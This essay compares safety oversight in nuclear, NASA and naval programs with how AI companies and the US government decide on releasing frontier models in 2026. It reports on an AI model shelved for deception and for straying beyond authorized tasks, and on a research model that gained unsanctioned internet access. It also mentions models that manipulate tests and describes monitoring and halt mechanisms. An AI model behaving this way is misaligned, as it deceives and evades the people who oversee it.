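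The AEC's regulators needed experiments, but the division that developed new reactors controlled the research. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the division ignored the regulators' requests to study reactors that could withstand a meltdown. It did not always tell them what projects would cost or when the work would be finished. A test reactor in Idaho fell years behind schedule because of a redesign, a shortage of money and poor management by the contractor. Breeder reactors took a growing share of the safety research budget. Licensing also weakened the case for more research, because White House budget officials asked why spending should rise when the AEC was already licensing plants it had judged safe.

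In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The test showed that the AEC's methods of predicting how cooling systems would behave were unreliable. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model was very different from a commercial reactor, whose core is twelve feet long. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote interim standards. The standards, issued in June 1971, limited how much heat a reactor could produce and forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called them "operationally vague and meaningless." Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts.

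The AEC held public hearings on the standards from January 1972 to July 1973. They lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, in which several of the agency's own experts criticized its position. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did not want its members to testify. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it insisted on giving the public its advice only in written consensus reports. This protected the committee from being drawn into a quarrel, but it also hid any disagreement among its members.

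The final rule of December 1973 lowered the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that the AEC refused to close or slow down twenty plants in the meantime, and that a federal court upheld the refusal. The Idaho reactor ran its first nuclear test of a coolant loss in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the AEC's methods predicted. The designs were better than the critics had feared, but the AEC had approved dozens of large reactors years before it had that evidence.

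### The breakup of the AEC and the 2025 order

By the early 1970s, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted to divide the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. Critics thought the agency was too close to the industry, and President Nixon hoped a new agency would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC in October 1974. The AEC's two successors began work on January 19, 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over reactor development, the weapons plants and the naval reactors. Congress had separated safety from production only for civilian power, and the weapons plants had no outside safety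 board until 1988.

The new regulator, the NRC, had a clearer duty, but much of its knowledge came from the AEC. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Regulators had spent years studying the sudden break of a large pipe and paid much less attention to small leaks. Walker and Wellock note that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC then stopped granting operating licenses until 1980 and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. It would have been harder for an agency that also had to promote nuclear power to order that pause.

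In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which brought promotion back into the regulator's work. It required the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also reduced the advisory panel to the minimum required by law. The NRC had to create a faster route for designs that the Defense or Energy Department had already tested, without reconsidering risks that those departments had addressed. A companion order set up a program in which the Department of Energy itself would authorize some test reactors, so that one department would both promote those reactors and judge their safety, as the AEC once did.

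The president also gained more influence over the commissioners. A February 2025 order had already required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit major rules to the White House for review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, without publicly giving a specific reason, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC is still a separate agency, but commissioners may now have more reason to fear dismissal if they delay a reactor.

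Some of the changes may be worthwhile, since slow licensing has drawbacks and Congress had already told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to become more efficient. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the recent reforms have improved efficiency, but warn that careless changes could undermine public confidence. The AEC lost public confidence in much the same way, by trying to settle the core cooling problem quickly to avoid delaying licensing.

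### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had no outside regulator. It set its own flight safety rules, bought the hardware and decided when to launch. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings in the booster joints held in hot gas, and the engineers believed that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

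NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the evidence. The evidence was incomplete, since gas had also damaged O-rings on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, and one of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the objection without their engineers' support. *Challenger* launched at 36 degrees and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

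President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. Thiokol lacked the bargaining power that DuPont had at Hanford. NASA's most senior launch officials had the clearest authority to stop the launch, but they had no reason to use it because they never heard about the engineers' objections.

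The commission also found that NASA had known about the O-ring problem for years. After serious O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, a manager at Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. Nobody invited safety staff to the discussion on the night before the launch. Marshall's safety and quality office reported to the official who oversaw hardware development. The commission recommended a safety office that would be independent of the shuttle program and report directly to the head of NASA.

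The sociologist Diane Vaughan questioned part of this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over several years, they and the engineers had come to treat damaged O-rings as normal because each flight had returned safely. If she is right, a separate safety office could have made the same mistake, particularly if its staff had relied on the same reviews.

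NASA created the office but gave it little power over the shuttle program. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had again been expected to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

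The board concluded that NASA had not done what the Rogers Commission intended. Safety staff at the space centers still depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. Under that rule, a manager could not have waived the O-ring constraint flight after flight.

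NASA's later practice was less strict than that. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed the launch of *Discovery* because foam might still break off the tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men did not appeal, partly because the crew could wait for rescue at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight was safe. Griffin could still overrule the objectors, but unlike NASA's leaders in 1986, he knew their views and made the decision in his own name.

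### The RBMK shutdown flaw

The operators at Chernobyl had a button to stop the reactor, and pressing it may have helped destroy the reactor. The plant used an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite blocks sustain the chain reaction and water carries away the heat. The button lowered neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so for the first few seconds the reaction could speed up in the bottom of the core.

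Soviet engineers observed this in 1983, during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the design institute informed the other RBMK plants and said it would change the rods, but it did not. The institute also recommended limits on how many rods operators could withdraw, but the plants did not put those limits into their instructions. The advisers thought many people had assumed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

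On April 26, 1986, during a delayed electrical test, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor had raised nearly all the control rods and switched off several protective systems. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers put most of the blame on the operators in their first report, in 1986, which relied on the Soviet account. They later judged that the shutdown may have been the decisive factor, though they could not be certain of the exact sequence. Walker and Wellock still describe the cause as a series of operator blunders. The operators did break rules, but nobody had made clear to them that the emergency button could be dangerous.

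The reactor's designers understood the flaw in its control rods, but they worked under a different ministry from Chernobyl's operators, which kept the two groups apart. INSAG-7 describes the state committee for nuclear safety as too weak to make the ministries act. After the accident, engineers modified the rods at the remaining RBMK reactors, so the flaw could have been fixed earlier.

### The naval reactor program

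The US naval reactor program fits poorly with a simple rule that safety and production must be separate. A single office designed the reactors, supervised their construction, trained the crews and set the safety rules. By 2003 the program reported more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Two of its submarines sank, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with a total of 228 people on board. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, though *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down when the crew needed its power to reach the surface. Much of the evidence for the program's safety record comes from the program itself, but a 1991 GAO review found the safety practices at its land sites adequate.

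Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982. According to the Nuclear Museum, in 1949 he headed both the nuclear power division of the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the naval reactors office. The second office belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so Rickover had two lines of authority. He could use his AEC position to refuse an admiral who wanted him to relax a standard, and his Navy position to press the AEC when it was slow to support him. When the Navy twice passed him over for promotion, which would have ended his career, members of Congress intervened, and their support helped put him in a position to delay a ship.

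Because Rickover held one job for thirty years, he would still be in charge when a bad decision came to light, while a shuttle manager or an AEC commissioner could expect to have moved on. He personally interviewed every officer who wanted to serve on a nuclear ship and went to sea on the first trials of most nuclear submarines. His engineers could check a contractor's work in detail, and his representatives at shipyards reported straight to him, so they did not have to persuade a local manager to pass on bad news.

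Rickover also stopped work on a design that his own office had sponsored. The program built two kinds of submarine reactor in the 1950s, one cooled by water and one by sodium. A full-scale prototype of the water-cooled type ran in Idaho in 1953, almost two years before the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea. The sodium-cooled reactor went into a second submarine, *Seawolf*, and developed leaks, so Rickover had it replaced with a water-cooled one. While he was giving up on sodium cooling, the AEC was approving a much larger sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, without the prototype that some AEC advisers wanted.

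Authority in the naval program was divided. Rickover's office controlled the reactors but did not command the fleet, and the admirals who wanted a submarine at sea by a certain date could not waive his technical rules. The AEC's advisory panel, and later the NRC, reviewed his designs but could not forbid them. This division of authority is why the *Columbia* board could praise the naval program and recommend an independent technical authority in the same report. By contrast, on the night before the *Challenger* launch, the managers who controlled the technical requirement were also trying to keep the schedule.

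Giving one office control of both design and safety does not guarantee good results. The Soviet navy was also a state program under military command, and its submarines had several fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 the *K-19* lost its reactor coolant at sea, and eight of the men who tried to repair it died of radiation sickness within weeks. The American program had advantages that others could not easily copy, such as generous funding and a small family of similar designs. There is also selection bias, because people study Rickover's office for its success, which Congress could not have known about in 1949.

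Attempts to apply Rickover's methods to civilian nuclear power had mixed results. Nuclear Engineering International's *Past present and future* traces the safety culture of today's plants to him. But all four operators in the control room at Three Mile Island had served in the nuclear Navy, and they cut the emergency cooling partly because their training had taught them never to let one of the reactor's tanks fill with water.

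Milton Shaw, a Rickover protégé, directed the AEC's reactor development division from 1964. The Idaho National Laboratory's history describes him as sharing Rickover's faith in excellence, quality control and backup systems. He insisted that the Idaho test reactor meet strict construction standards, even though its purpose was to undergo an accident. This delayed the evidence regulators needed about emergency cooling. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, an opinion article in Physics Today by a former Los Alamos employee, blames Shaw for doing lasting harm to safety by concentrating the civilian program on the breeder reactor.

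Shaw had Rickover's technical standards and much of his control, but his incentives were different. Rickover would have been responsible if a naval reactor failed. If emergency cooling failed in a commercial plant, the regulators who had licensed it would have had to explain why, while Congress and the commissioners judged Shaw mainly on the breeder. The naval record therefore weakens the claim that safety must always have its own agency, but it does not support leaving safety to any capable manager with a production target. Without someone like Rickover, a separate body is more dependable, but it needs its own engineers and research money as well as the power to stop the work. The AEC's regulators depended on Shaw for their experiments, and NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for their budget.

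## Who decides on safety inside AI companies

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. He is also responsible for sales and for keeping up with rivals, much as NASA's shuttle managers controlled both the technical rules and the launch schedule. Each company has a body outside management that is meant to restrain him.

### From testing to release

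Frontier AI companies test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Testers may ask it to plan the production of a biological weapon, break into a practice computer network or do an AI researcher's job. The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, covers both known and new types of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Staff experts gather the evidence in a Risk Report, which must also explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the remaining danger. Colleagues criticize the draft before it goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with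 training or release, then tell the board. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, who, like Amodei, is a co-founder.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report, along with the two executives, if a major reason for proceeding is that rivals' models already create a danger and Anthropic's own models add little to it. But Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so many models come out between them. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring such release decisions to go to the board.

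The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of capability. A "High" model could make it easier to cause severe harm in existing ways, and a "Critical" model could create new ways to cause it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires safeguards before the company releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides.

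OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework still defines its own approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its older rules, most of which date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

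Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, requires staff to write a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level," and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. An earlier version named several councils that might make that judgment, including one led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory. One executive may find a council harder to pressure than a single deputy, but all of these bodies belong to Google or its laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused.

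### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect that mission. Its five seats are for trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three.

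The trust has no direct power to stop a release, except when a Risk Report needs its approval. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a report and to reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. The board must consult the trust before changing the safety policy but does not need its consent. If Amodei wanted to release a model the trustees thought dangerous, they would have to either persuade the directors to intervene or replace some of them, and the model might already be on sale by then.

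The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one of the trust's four seats was empty and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore held only three of the six filled seats and could be outvoted. The charter has changed since then, but the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

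Employees can also limit the trust's choice of directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a rule for one of the trust's four board seats. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and let employees vote. The seat matters because without it the trust's directors and the founders' directors would be tied at three each. A commentator in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

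Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its four members were Neil Shah, a global health expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They can recognize a badly run company, but they need outside help to judge whether an alignment test is any good, so their power to order an external review is probably more useful than it sounds.

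### Altman's dismissal and the attorneys general

OpenAI's board had more formal power over its chief executive than Anthropic's trustees do. In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public almost no details. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many employees also hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

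A law firm that reviewed the episode found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had caused the dismissal. The episode therefore leaves open what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model and published its evidence, but it shows that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and be unable to use it if the staff will follow him elsewhere. Hyman Rickover could delay a Navy ship partly because members of Congress supported him, and OpenAI's directors had no comparable support. Employees at Anthropic now have a formal vote as well as the threat of leaving, and many hold shares.

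In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over the nonprofit's charitable assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object, and they attached conditions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Delaware also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

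The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can observe the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, though management prepares much of it. In September 2026 the foundation added a second director with no vote at the company, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. Many of the other directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

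OpenAI's committee is in a stronger position than Anthropic's trust because it can stop a release directly, and because OpenAI would risk a dispute with two state governments if it took that power away. The committee hasn't yet had to use the power in public against Altman's wishes. OpenAI's managers, not the committee, publicly explained the company's main decisions to hold back work in 2026.

### Models held back and training paused

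Anthropic's policy gave Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer the decision to restrict Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners. Outsiders could confirm that the public had no access, and the partners could judge the model's abilities. It is harder to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up. A restricted release also advertised the model to the large organizations most likely to pay for it.

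OpenAI's decisions that summer followed a breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In early August, the company slowed the release of its Astra model because the model could carry out cyberattacks. A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

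On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks and affected models the company was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the largest planned run remained on hold. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented the measures to reporters. They included a monitoring system that, according to Fortune (2026), gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or test. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it covers.

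This rule now requires OpenAI's staff to prove that continuing is safe, which reverses the burden on engineers before the *Challenger* launch, who had to prove that flying was unsafe. The rule applies only when the monitoring system detects a problem.

Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary. Two weeks later it paused some training too, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

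In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

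OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that, once someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra never appeared, but they had to rely on the company's word about whether a training run had stopped. Employees and cloud providers might contradict a false claim, but most have a duty of confidentiality. Companies also have a reason to publicize their caution and keep quiet about risks they decided to take. These cases show that managers with a schedule to meet sometimes accept a delay, but the public record can't show how often they reject one.

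### A company can rewrite its own rules

A company that writes its own safety framework can change it when following it becomes expensive. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company replaced this system on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

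Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued in the policy that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them. In April it added that it remains free to pause at other times.

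The argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company may not make the world safer. But any of Anthropic's rivals could use the same argument, and then nobody would have to pause. The argument resembles Compton and Oppenheimer's reasoning about a German bomb. It was also obvious in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise, that a rival might be careless. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on that promise when making important decisions.

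OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also allow for weaker safeguards if competitors don't adopt them. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind warned in its framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did. Under California's SB 53, large developers still choose their own thresholds, but if they make an important change to their framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

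### Anthropic's statement of November 10

The most important test of Anthropic's revised policy so far concerns its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold can be reached in two ways. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely.

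The doubling applies to a rate of growth. Suppose that in a normal year, more computing power makes training three times as effective, and better algorithms make it three times as effective again. Together they produce a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, Anthropic would fit two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

An 18-fold improvement would therefore fall well short of the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall short too, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

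Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July version made the threshold harder to reach by excluding a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In August the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, although METR, an outside evaluator, calculated 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the same report.

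On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the announcement. Companies are liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic's plan to sell shares gave it a strong reason to disclose the finding.

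Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. Under its policy, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for harmful behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic alignment tests. At least one disinterested outside expert must review its reports on these measures. By April, Anthropic had started some of this work, including its security research projects.

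The stricter recommendations for the industry call for protection against theft by the most capable governments and against misuse by insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic has not committed to meeting them unilaterally. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the finding's implications and promised further reports.

Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after making it stricter, so the revisions did not let it avoid the threshold. But after the February rewrite, reaching it led to monitoring, research and review rather than a pause. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. This was a good reason to act on a forecast, but the company did not explain which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

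### Capability thresholds and accident probabilities

Carl Walske's 1968 limits for nuclear weapons capped the probability of an accident, for example at one in a million for a nuclear detonation in a fire or crash. A capability threshold only describes what a model can do, so a company whose model crosses one still has to estimate how likely harm is and decide how much risk to accept. That risk also depends on who can use the model. Restricting Mythos to selected partners reduced the number of people who could misuse it without changing its abilities.

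Companies have good reasons to measure a model's abilities instead of the probability that it will cause harm. Engineers at Sandia could study how heat affected a circuit and design a part that would fail safely, but no comparable physics can predict how many people will try to misuse a model or how many will get past its safeguards. Testers can measure a model's abilities before anyone gets hurt. But Anthropic warns in its policy that models, unlike bomb components, may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

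Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it attaches no probability or other number to either phrase. The company describes its Risk Reports in its log as quantifying risk, but its policy sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. Anthropic concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

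Nobody could verify Walske's numbers directly either, but the laboratories that designed the weapons could not change his limits. When the Drell panel examined the stockpile 22 years later, it could compare the weapons with stable safety criteria. Anthropic, by contrast, published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Some revisions corrected mistakes, which are hard to avoid in a young field, but every revision makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company is becoming safer.

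### Commercial pressure and commercial caution

Anthropic needs to keep selling better models to pay its bills. It raised about $117 billion from the November share sale after fees, but Zinner puts its long-term spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due within a year. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI. Its business plan therefore centers on the same acceleration that its safety policy treats as a danger.

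Anthropic faces less pressure from shareholders than an ordinary company would. Amazon and Google each own more than 13 percent of it, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection if investors sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. Amazon and Google still have influence because Anthropic depends on them for computing power and Google's financing comes with conditions. There is no public evidence that either has used that influence to hurry a release.

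AI companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files and accounts won't want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions, so the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. A serious breach can also drive away customers, lead to lawsuits or prompt the government to order a model off the market.

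These incentives work best when the customer would suffer from a fault and could notice it. They are weaker when strangers would suffer, as in an attack with a biological weapon, or when the danger arises in a company's own research before any customer sees the model. OpenAI's monitoring goes somewhat further than customers demanded. The company said it would not charge customers for the extra computing, although it would benefit if the monitoring prevented another breach.

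DuPont could insist on a safer design at Hanford because it did not need the job. The leading AI companies have built their whole business on frontier models, and Axios noted in August that OpenAI had paused some work but that neither it nor Anthropic was stopping. Both companies have asked for limits that would also apply to their rivals. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Under common rules, each company would lose less ground to rivals by being cautious, though each would have a reason to lobby for rules that it already meets.

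## How the US government gained power over AI releases

Until June 2026, an American AI company could release a model as soon as its managers approved it. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let federal testers see major models before release, but no law required the government's permission. By the end of that month, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had approved the first customers for one of OpenAI's. They did this through an executive order, an export rule and a request, without a new law from Congress.

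### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had refused to sign an earlier draft because it was too regulatory, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. The only major difference the post identified was a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for pre-release review. Under it, a developer could give the government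 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

The NSA's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. The companies' own safety frameworks also cover biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, so a developer might consider a model dangerous that falls outside the federal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, the focus of President Biden's 2023 order, to security against attacks. It also warns that the review could miss dangers if 30 days is too short to find them or if major developers decline to take part.

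The order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a new statute or an existing one, and the order does not invoke an existing one. A clause standard in executive orders also bars anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. A developer therefore had no duty to submit a model, but it also had no remedy under the order if officials treated the review as compulsory.

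### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the agencies had finished the benchmark or the framework. The two products use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and others tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

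At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect without public notice or comment. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the June 12 letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

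It was unclear whether the law reached that far. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, probably qualify as technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a server and get answers back, and Commerce had classified similar cloud services as outside the rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

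Rozenshtein, a law professor, still considered the authority plausible because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to develop a cyberweapon. Bloomberg published the letter the day after his article appeared, and the letter's wording gave that theory little support. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter applied to the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, yet it barred foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23.

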